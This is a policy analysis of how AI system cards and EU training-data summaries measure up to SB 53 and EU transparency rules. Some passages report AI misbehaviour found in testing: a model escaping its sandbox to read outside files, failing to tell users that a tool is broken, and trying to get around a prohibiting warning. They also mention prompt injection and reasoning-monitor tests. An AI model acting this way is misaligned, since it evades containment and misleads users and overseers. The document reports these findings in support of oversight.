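| Do the EU's public summaries reveal more about training data than cards did? | Little more | Yes, and for every provider | Only in categories too broad to use |
| Does the EU regulator receive information that no card held? | Mostly familiar material in a new format | Yes, including what companies would never publish | Possibly, but the public learns nothing from it |
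| Had developers already disclosed training compute and energy use? | Yes, or they had the figures on file | Too few had, so the duty produces new figures | The figures stay with the regulator |
| What does redaction change? | Developers omit what they always omitted | Readers can now see that something is missing, and why | The exceptions cover the most useful parts |
| Do updated models get new documents? | About as often as before | More reliably | Only when developers decide that a change is substantial |
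| Did developers with little record of publishing start to report? | There were few of them at the frontier | Yes, and this is the main gain | Yes, with the bare minimum |
| Did the writing change once false statements carried penalties? | Hardly | It became more accurate | It became vaguer |

The answers may not all support the same view. A law could change nothing at the three or four companies with the longest system cards and still lead another company to publish its first safety report. Some questions are also easier to settle than others. Anyone can compare an old card with a new one and check for the listed items, but outsiders cannot read the EU's confidential files, and a change in tone could have many causes.

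The claim that the law stops developers from cutting back their reporting is the hardest to test, because a cutback that the law prevented can't be observed. The closest available evidence would be a developer that reported less on subjects the law doesn't cover, which in California include sycophancy and energy use, while keeping up its reporting on catastrophic risk. That pattern would suggest that the legal duty was sustaining the reporting on catastrophic risk. If both kinds of reporting continued to grow, habit or competition would explain the growth at least as well as the law would.

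## California's required items checked against earlier system cards

By late 2025, leading developers' system cards already covered the most important items on California's list, the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. They covered outside evaluation less consistently. They included few of the seven basic items, such as the release date and supported languages, which companies often put on launch or policy pages instead.

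Two cards from September 2026 show what leading developers publish now that SB 53 applies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations and has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company rated Critical for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks.

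The evidence on earlier practice is less complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 by subject, so it shows what OpenAI and Google covered but not every detail in each section. The California report that preceded SB 53 quoted risk findings from the 2025 cards for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Anthropic, the main evidence is its own statement. When it endorsed the bill, the company said its system cards were an example of the practices the bill would formalise. The latest Google card in the comparison, for Gemini 3, came out before SB 53 took effect, so the table can't show what Google changed afterwards.

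| Item on California's list | Evidence from before 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Website address | Present: companies posted cards on their own sites | Present, on the title page | Present: the card is on OpenAI's site |
| 2. Means of contact | Part of the 2018 model card template | Present: a link to the support page | No section |
| 3. Release date | Part of the 2018 template | Present, as the date of the card | Present: "Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra" |
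| 4. Languages | No clear evidence | Partial: "Claude is multilingual", but no list | No section |
| 5. Forms of output | No clear evidence | Present: "Claude outputs text only" | No section |
| 6. Intended uses | Part of the 2018 template | Partial: "available for general use" | No section |
| 7. Restrictions on use | Out-of-scope uses in the 2018 template; OpenAI's usage policies | Present: a link to the usage policy | Partial: stricter limits for users under 18 |
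| 8. Assessments of catastrophic risk | Present for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | Present | Present |
| 9. Results of those assessments | Present for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Present | Present |
| 10. Extent of third-party involvement | Present for GPT-5 | Present, in several chapters | Present, in several chapters |
| 11. Other steps under the framework | Partial: GPT-5's card described system-level protections | Partial | Present |

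"No section" means none of the card's main headings is about the item. OpenAI may still give the information in a passing sentence or on another page, so the entry does not show that the company broke the law.

### Addresses, dates and languages

Anthropic put nearly all the basic items in a three-page introduction to a card of more than 200 pages. It is doubtful whether the card covers two of them, languages and intended uses. Anthropic wrote that Claude usually answers in the user's language and that "output quality varies by language", but it did not list the languages. The card describes who may use each version and, at length, what the model does well, but it doesn't quite state what the model is for. Both passages may be enough, because SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed either item must be.

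OpenAI arranged its card differently. The contents list runs from safety and robustness through health, hallucinations and alignment to the assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The short chapter on data and training does not give the model's languages or forms of output, although it is the natural place for them and the equivalent section of Anthropic's card includes both.

Companies often publish facts of this kind when they announce a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch post for the next version, includes the release date, the price and who can use which version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as one "for everyday work". These phrases are the closest thing to a statement of intended uses in the post's introduction, and they read like advertising.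 The 2018 model card template was more demanding because it also covered the uses a model was *not* suited to.

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires "a transparency report containing all of the following" and lets a system card serve as that report. It is less clear whether a system card, a launch post and a policy page could together count as the report. If they can't, the law's main effect on the seven basic items is to put them in one document.

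For most of the items, I doubt that helps anyone. 

A website address gives no new information to someone reading the card on Anthropic's website. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards at length, remarked in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that many things have to be in a card in case something goes wrong but "look exactly the way you would expect", and he did his best to skip them.

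A few of the basic items have some use. The report is due when the model is deployed, so the release date lets anyone check whether the developer published it on time. A list of languages would help a researcher check whether the safety tests covered the languages in which people use the model. The basic items also matter more for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, because they are the only things its report must contain.

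A few sentences in Anthropic's introduction probably exist because of legislation. Anthropic explains there that its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, and it names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area. A voluntary card would have little need for either statement. The sentence about text output could just as easily have been carried over from earlier cards. Comparing the introductions of successive cards would help settle this. The law is the likely reason if several developers added such a sentence soon after 1 January 2026, but not if the sentence was already there in 2024.

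### Risk assessments and their results

On these two items, the codification view is right about OpenAI and Google, whose 2025 cards contained both assessments and results.

The 2026 cards go well beyond the two summaries that SB 53 requires. Anthropic's chapter on tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for catastrophic risk, takes up 31 pages, and the chapter on cybersecurity another 14. The main results fit into a few paragraphs of the executive summary, and a developer that published only those paragraphs would arguably have supplied both required summaries. In them, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On alignment, meaning whether the model acts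 as its developer intends, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low.

The cards' headings don't exactly match the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chapter has sections on chemical and biological risks, on autonomy and on alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists three categories of capability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Neither company has a heading for nuclear or radiological weapons, which the definition also covers. OpenAI reports on self-improvement, which the definition doesn't mention by name.

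These differences may all be lawful, because a developer only has to summarise the assessments that its own framework provides for. But this also means that almost any developer that follows its framework and reports on the tests will satisfy the two items, whatever the tests cover.

### How far outsiders were involved

SB 53 requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" but doesn't define "extent." A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply with one sentence saying so.

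OpenAI had voluntarily arranged for several outside organisations to test GPT-5, but this practice was uneven across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that only some companies gave third parties a chance to assess their models before release.

Both September 2026 cards name outside evaluators and report some of their findings. Anthropic wrote that it ran most of its evaluations in-house. It also gave outsiders different versions of the model, including versions with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and used their input in its risk judgements and its decision to launch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how far the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Another outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment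 meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

OpenAI's system card has separate sections for alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The institute also examined how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. The company Gray Swan tested the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads.

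Readers of either card can therefore learn who tested what, but they will find it harder to judge how much weight to give the findings. That depends on what access the evaluators had and whether they could publish a result the company disliked. Anthropic refers readers to its compliance framework for how it works with outside experts.

Two agreements from late 2026 cover what outside evaluators can see and publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees, which it compared to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto the reports themselves. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce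 and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

No law required these agreements. The companies may have had Illinois's new requirement for outside evaluation in mind, but they agreed to more than California required.

The results can also reach the public outside the system card. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that this was Anthropic's first launch since a third-party report appeared. That report was METR's assessment of AI research and development at Anthropic, dated 5 November, four days before the launch. The contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), show that the new model's card had its own section on METR's findings about the model's capabilities.

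The leading companies' practice on this item now goes further than the law requires, which counts against the idea that SB 53 drives it. The reporting duty could still matter if a company decided to involve outsiders less. Anthropic may be free to end METR's access, but its next transparency report would have to summarise the extent of outside involvement, and readers could compare that report with the last one.

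### "Other steps" under the framework

The eleventh and vaguest item requires a large developer to summarise the "other steps" it took to fulfil its frontier AI framework for the model. The framework must cover ten matters. Risk assessment and outside evaluators have their own items on California's list. The remaining matters include applying safeguards, reviewing the assessments before deciding to release the model, protecting the weights from theft, responding to incidents, internal governance, and the risks of using the model inside the company. A full summary would explain what the developer did about each of these for the model.

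OpenAI's card comes closest to such an answer. Its chapter on how the company used GPT-6 Astra internally before release ties the measures to the framework: "our Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even for internal deployment". OpenAI encrypted checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and tightened access to them. A system monitored all work in which the model used software tools and alerted people who could stop a task. Staff could use the model only after it passed alignment tests, and at first only under restrictions. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet the new rules.

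The card also explains part of the decision process. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, a product made up of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The appendix summarizes an internal safeguards report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

Anthropic's steps are more scattered. According to the card, Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and Anthropic left a wider safety margin in the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. For other details, the card refers readers to the compliance framework and a separate risk report from August 2026. To check whether Anthropic fulfilled its framework, a reader has to collect the steps from several chapters and documents and match them to the framework's requirements. The "partial" rating is a close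 call, because someone who counted every safeguard as a step would mark the item present.

Developers also described safeguards before 2026, sometimes by referring to older documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, dated 11 December 2025, introduced GPT-5.2 and described the company's approach to safety mitigations as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. The chapter on internal use in the GPT-6 Astra card gives a much fuller account of a company following its own rules.

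OpenAI gives reasons other than SB 53 for the difference. It introduced strict controls after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which exposed weaknesses in how it ran training and evaluations, and strengthened them when it found that Astra might reach the Critical level. These events explain the controls, but not necessarily OpenAI's decision to describe them publicly. SB 53 doesn't specify whether safeguards for internal use belong in the public report as "other steps" or only in the confidential summaries for the state.

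### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure what was normal across the industry, which a few cards from the best-known companies can't show. The California report relied on the index's 2024 edition. The 2025 edition is a useful baseline for both laws because its scores were final by October 2025, when the EU duties had applied for about two months and SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

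Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies scores out of 100, based on 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of adequate disclosure. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices.

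The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But most of the companies that were also in the 2024 edition scored lower too. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. In some cases, a company had stopped disclosing information it used to publish.

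The rise in 2024 happened because the researchers began asking companies to prepare reports for the index, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. This outside pressure increased disclosure without any law, but much of the gain was gone a year later. This is some of the best evidence for the obligation view's claim that voluntary transparency can shrink.

However, SB 53 does not require disclosure on the subjects that companies in the index disclosed least about, which were training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the models' effects on the economy. It does require risk evaluations, which Wan and colleagues found that companies "tend to disclose", although outsiders could rarely reproduce the tests. California mostly required the kind of information that companies were already inclined to publish, so a developer could meet every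 requirement and still score low on the index.

The scores show little sign that European policy had had much effect by then. Companies that had signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but most of the difference came from the indicators on distribution and use, such as those on usage policies. If the new duty to publish a summary of training content had made signatories more open, the difference should have appeared in the indicators on training data. Signatories may also have been more open to begin with. Two months was a short time for any effect to appear, especially as models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

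Wan and colleagues concluded that the differences between companies mostly reflected how much each one cared about transparency, rather than pressure on the whole industry. They did not expect market forces to bring improvement on many of the subjects companies were most secretive about.

### What the cards contain beyond the law

Both of the September 2026 cards cover many subjects that neither California nor the EU requires developers to report to the public:

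- **Harm to individual users.** Anthropic tested how its model handles child safety, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI has a set of tests for users under 18, with categories such as emotional reliance and age-restricted goods.
- **Politics.** Anthropic reported on political even-handedness and the integrity of elections.
- **Accuracy.** Both companies measured hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, and both tested answers to medical questions.
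- **Model welfare.** Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and studied its preferences and apparent distress, in case such things matter morally.
- **Capabilities.** Anthropic compared the model with others on coding, mathematics, science and office work.
- **Labour.** Anthropic described its standards for the crowd workers who help to train and test its models.

In Anthropic's card, the chapters on everyday safeguards, model welfare and capabilities take up about 85 pages, nearly twice as many as the chapters on catastrophic risk and cybersecurity. The capabilities chapter is clearly useful commercially, because customers want to know how good the model is. Commercial use is a much weaker explanation for the 27 pages on model welfare.

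Alignment testing is harder to classify. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control, so some of these tests may fall under the required summaries, but much of the detail clearly goes beyond what those summaries require. For example, OpenAI measured how often its models fail to tell a user that the model's search tool is broken. GPT-6 Astra failed in 1.6 percent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 77.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In 17.4 percent of runs in another test, GPT-6 Astra kept trying to get around a warning that prohibited an action. Anthropic wrote that it was reporting the sandbox incident "for transparency".

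Eight months after SB 53 took effect, both companies were still publishing long accounts of subjects the law doesn't mention, including unflattering results. Habit, competition and pressure from outside researchers explain that material better than the law does. The November card for Fable 5.2 followed the same pattern, and Mowshowitz noted that its model welfare assessment contained few surprises.

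## The EU's public summary of training data

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source models, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. SB 53 doesn't cover training data, and Wan and colleagues found it to be among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Leading developers' system cards already included about a paragraph on training data, and the summaries they published in 2026 add some facts. But as of August 2026, no provider had listed the websites it scraped, which is probably the part of the form that copyright owners need most.

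### The Commission's template

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary began. It requires providers to cover every stage of training, from the first large run to later fine-tuning. The template has a section on general information, a list of data sources and a short section on data processing.

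In the general section, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the date the model went on the EU market, the latest date of data collection and the languages in the data. It then ticks the types of data it used (text, images, audio, video or other), describes the content and picks a size range for each type. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the ranges are less than 1 billion, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit, so developers that used 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens tick the same box. Providers don't have to disclose how much data came from each source. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for watering down the think tank's own blueprint for the form, which called for exact figures on size and composition.

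The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset that anyone can download for free. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public-dataset material of the same type used in training. For example, a provider that uses 8 trillion tokens of text from public datasets must name any dataset that contributed more than 240 billion and can describe the rest in general terms. The Commission measures size after filtering, and providers may not split a dataset to get under the threshold.

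The form requires much less detail about private data. If a provider has licensed material from rights holders, it answers yes and ticks the type of data, without naming the other party. The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about the agreements because they signed them, but a publisher's authors may not know that it has licensed their books. Providers must name private datasets from other third parties only if the use of those datasets is already publicly known.

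The longest set of questions concerns web crawling. The provider must name its crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically), explain their purpose, and describe how they treat paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. It must also state when it collected the data and from what kinds of site, and list the top 10 percent of domain names, ranked by the amount of content it took from them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If each had scraped 3 million domains, a large developer would list 300,000 and a start-up 1,000.

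MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the domain rule. The Commission's notes don't fully resolve this, because they describe the list as in "summarised narrative form", while the template itself suggests a downloadable file. For domains below the cut-off, the Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site.

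Providers must also state whether they trained on users' conversations with their models or on data from their other services, and describe those services. Providers that trained on another model's output, known as synthetic data, must name that model if it is on the market, so a completed form could reveal that a company had trained on output from a competitor's model. A catch-all field covers everything else, such as digitised books and data labelled by paid workers. The processing section covers the removal of illegal content and copyright opt-outs. EU copyright law lets developers mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right.

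### Claude Opus 5's summary and system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with both a system card and a public summary of its training data. The system card has more than 190 pages, but only one paragraph covers where the training data came from. Anthropic described the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Most of the paragraph is about how the company's crawler behaves. The table compares that paragraph and the few lines after it with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

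| Subject | Public summary | System card passage |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images | Nothing |
| Audio and video | "Not applicable" | Nothing |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | "Public" datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes, text and images | Nothing on licences |
| Other private data | Yes, text and images | "Private" datasets |
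| Crawling | ClaudeBot, from March 2024 to July 2026 | ClaudeBot, without dates |
| Websites | Kinds of site, such as reference and maths sites | "Public websites" |
| User data | Chats and coding sessions, from feedback or with permission; employees' use of internal models | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | Text and images, some from unreleased Anthropic models | "Generated by other models" |
| Offline sources | "Acquired physical texts" | Nothing |
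| Languages in the data | Seven examples, including Basque and Breton | Nothing |
| Cleaning | Filtering and blocking of illegal content | Deduplication and classification |
| Most recent data | Some from July 2026 | Knowledge cutoff of May 2026 |

The summary gives the rough scale of the data and shows that Anthropic has paid licences for some of it, that some came from users and staff, and that some came from physical texts. None of this is in the card's passage. The line about physical texts is notable because Anthropic settled the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion in 2025. But the line gives no titles or quantities and doesn't show how Anthropic acquired the texts.

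The company's cards used to include one of these facts. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 card for Claude 4, which listed data from users who had opted in. By July 2026 the equivalent passage no longer mentioned users. Anthropic may have removed this detail because the EU form now covers it. It may also have been reducing its disclosures anyway, in which case the legal duty kept the information public. The two documents alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

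Several answers in the summary are less specific than the form requires. The Commission asks for a list of domains, but Anthropic described kinds of site and added that the data included .com, .org and .net addresses. It gave only the types of AI model that produced its synthetic data, and it described its private datasets very broadly, as covering "diverse domains and content types".

### Who has published, and how well

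For months after the duty began, the leading developers published no summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported in December 2025 that the developers of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 had offered only brief descriptions in model cards. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the form but didn't carry its title. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that the leading developers still hadn't published summaries.

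*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, gives the count on 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. All six of those companies had published at least one summary by that date or soon after. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80 summaries and 46 models that apparently lacked one.

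This sequence is good evidence for the obligation view. The legal duty was the same in January as in August, so the prospect of fines explains the change better than habit or the mere existence of the law. Some companies may also have needed time. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required.

The 80 include older Microsoft models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries weren't due until August 2027. The list of 46 is preliminary, and a summary for one model may legally cover its variants. For example, the lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 46, fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are IBM's. The lab has found no summaries from IBM, the top scorer in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in early August. ByteDance,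 DeepSeek and Tencent have since published theirs, while Alibaba and Moonshot appear on neither list.

Nobody keeps an official register of the summaries, as Maynard found when compiling a set of them in July, so any count depends on how well researchers search. The Commission wants providers to display the summary clearly on their websites and wherever else they distribute the model. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act.

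Blankvoort and colleagues built the AI Accountability Lab's grading system, which has 242 checks, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted by importance. The checks produce one grade for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and another for usefulness (how easily people can obtain and understand the information). Of the 64 summaries graded by December, six earned an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI received C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56 percent for transparency and 49 percent for usefulness, but the part on crawled data only 24 percent for usefulness.

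A C grade does not mean that a company broke the law. The graders treat the form's optional fields as compulsory to reward providers that volunteer more, so a provider that supplied only the legal minimum would lose marks. They also skip questions that don't apply. This helps companies such as Bria AI, which had little to disclose because it trained only on licensed data. In the original study, one person scored each summary and a second checked the result, which is a weaker test than having two people score it independently.

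The lab's specific complaints are harder to dismiss. Besides the missing domain lists, it objected that most providers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, didn't say which version they used. The archive changes with each release, so nobody can check whether a particular page was included without knowing the version. Mistral didn't name its crawler, so site owners can't block it by name. Google issued single documents for broad families of models.

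### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the office asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the office had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking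 the underlying duty is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Virkkunen's description suggests that the office started with missing summaries rather than vague ones. A company that published a thin summary and replied to informal questions might not have heard from the office. The office has the power, however, to check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and to demand corrections.

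### Whether a list of sources is enough

Even a perfect summary wouldn't tell a novelist whether a model had been trained on her book, because the form doesn't require titles. This is an example of what Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. Questioning the model wouldn't settle the matter either, since a model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check that a summary is complete.

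Even a full list of sources would not show that the use was lawful. That depends on details such as the terms of a licence or whether a site's owner had opted out before the site was crawled. The Commission warns in the form that a free dataset may contain copyrighted material, and the AI Office won't check whether a developer used particular works.

The European Commission argues that the summaries help rights holders assess what kinds of content a developer used and how far it met the legal conditions for text and data mining. For example, a newspaper that opted out in 2023 might find its domain on a list with a crawling period of 2024 to 2026. It would then know which developer to question and have something concrete to bring to mediation or a court, although the listing alone would not prove its case. Without the list, the newspaper might not know that it has a claim.

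This is a fair defence of the form as the Commission designed it, but it relies on the domain list, so it works less well for the summaries developers have published. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about scraped domains that would bear on the dispute.

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law separate from SB 53, has a looser requirement than the EU's. Developers of generative AI systems must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic posted broad descriptions with no details of specific datasets. Developers have given vague answers in Europe too, but the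 EU form has a separate box for each item, so evasive answers are easier to spot. Maynard (2026) compared 11 entries from nine providers and argues that the EU summaries create a comparable record of source categories that didn't exist before, though the figures are unaudited.

The rules may still change. The Commission can revise the template, and a consultation that closed on 3 November covered the use of copyrighted work in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). The quickest improvement for rights holders, however, would be for the AI Office to require providers to supply the domain lists that the existing form already calls for, which would need no new law.

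## What the EU regulator receives and the public does not

The Model Report, the fullest account of a model's dangers that EU rules require, goes to the AI Office. It is supposed to include several things that leading developers' system cards leave out, including random samples from safety tests, the conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold, and the company's plans for the next six months. It is hard to find out what real Model Reports contain, because developers don't have to publish them in full and the AI Office keeps them confidential.

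### The Model Report, measure by measure

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the report's contents into five measures, 7.1 to 7.5. A provider may cover several models in one report if it can't explain one without the others. The table compares the main contents with the September 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. "Not at all" means neither card has a main section on the item, though either may mention it briefly.

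| Content of the Model Report | Measure | In the September 2026 cards? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training method and data | 7.1 | In part: short, general passages |
| Versions of the model and how their safeguards differ | 7.1 | Largely, for Claude: the card covers both Fable and Mythos |
| Model specification | 7.1 | In full, but in separate public documents |
| System prompt | 7.1 | Not at all, though Anthropic has published those for its own apps |
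| Why the risk is acceptable, with safety margins | 7.2 | In part: conclusions and some of the reasoning |
| Conditions under which that argument would fail | 7.2 | Not at all |
| How the company decided to go ahead | 7.2 | In part |
| All relevant evaluation results, with methods | 7.3 | In part: many results, less on method |
| At least five random samples from each evaluation | 7.3 | Not at all |
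| Safety and security measures | 7.3 | In part |
| Plans for the next six months | 7.3 | Not at all |
| Reports by outside evaluators | 7.4 | In part: summaries of their findings |
| Discoveries that change the wider risk | 7.5 | In part: tests of how well people can follow the model's reasoning |

Measure 7.1 covers what the model is and how it should behave. The provider describes how people use the model, including any role it has in building, supervising or testing other AI models. It also supplies a model specification, which sets out the principles the model should follow, which principles and instructions take priority, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. The provider must also include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

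A specification helps a reader tell whether a model's behaviour is a malfunction or the developer's choice. If a model won't state the lethal dose of a common painkiller, a test result records the refusal but doesn't show whether the developer intended it. OpenAI publishes such a document, the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. The measure lets providers answer with web links, so the AI Office may receive little about specifications that the public can't already see, much as the codification view predicts. The requirement for system prompts is less clear, because businesses that build on a model usually write their own, and the measure doesn't specify whether the provider must submit the prompts from all its products or just one.

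Measure 7.2 requires the provider to give its argument for releasing the model. Under the Code, a provider normally sorts each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must then leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or people get round the safeguards.

Suppose a developer starts its dangerous tier at a score of 60 percent on laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and a new model scores 53 percent. If better prompting raised earlier models' scores by 10 points after release, the new model could plausibly reach 63 percent, and the developer should treat it as already in the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so much depends on whether the AI Office challenges the margin the developer chooses.

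The public cards give the conclusions of such arguments, though Anthropic puts part of its reasoning in a separate risk report. The cards don't list the foreseeable conditions under which those conclusions would no longer hold, which Measure 7.2 requires the developer to write down in advance. For example, an argument that relies on filters to block questions about pathogens would fail if someone stole the model's weights or found a reliable way past the filters. The developer must also explain how it reached its decision and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced it. OpenAI's appendix on dots comes fairly close to this.

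The longest measure, 7.3, requires the provider to submit "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", with the tasks, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities, and comparisons with human performance where they apply. System cards also contain many results, but the developer chooses which to include, and Wan and colleagues found that outsiders could rarely reproduce the tests.

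The random samples are the most useful addition. System cards describe individual episodes, such as Claude's escape from its sandbox, but the developer picked them. The regulator receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so an official can check whether a score measures what it seems to measure. The samples might show that the grader marked good answers as wrong, or that the model failed because a tool was broken.

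Five samples are likely to show a common fault but not a rare one. If a fault affects 20 percent of runs, the chance that at least one sample shows it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If it affects 1 percent of runs, the chance is about 5 percent, and the office would need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The measure allows the office to ask for more samples.

Every provider has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It isn't on California's list of catastrophic risks, and none of the severe-risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent cards matches it, although Anthropic's election tests partly overlap with it. For each risk, the provider estimates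 the probability and severity of harm, and compares the risk that remains with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability.

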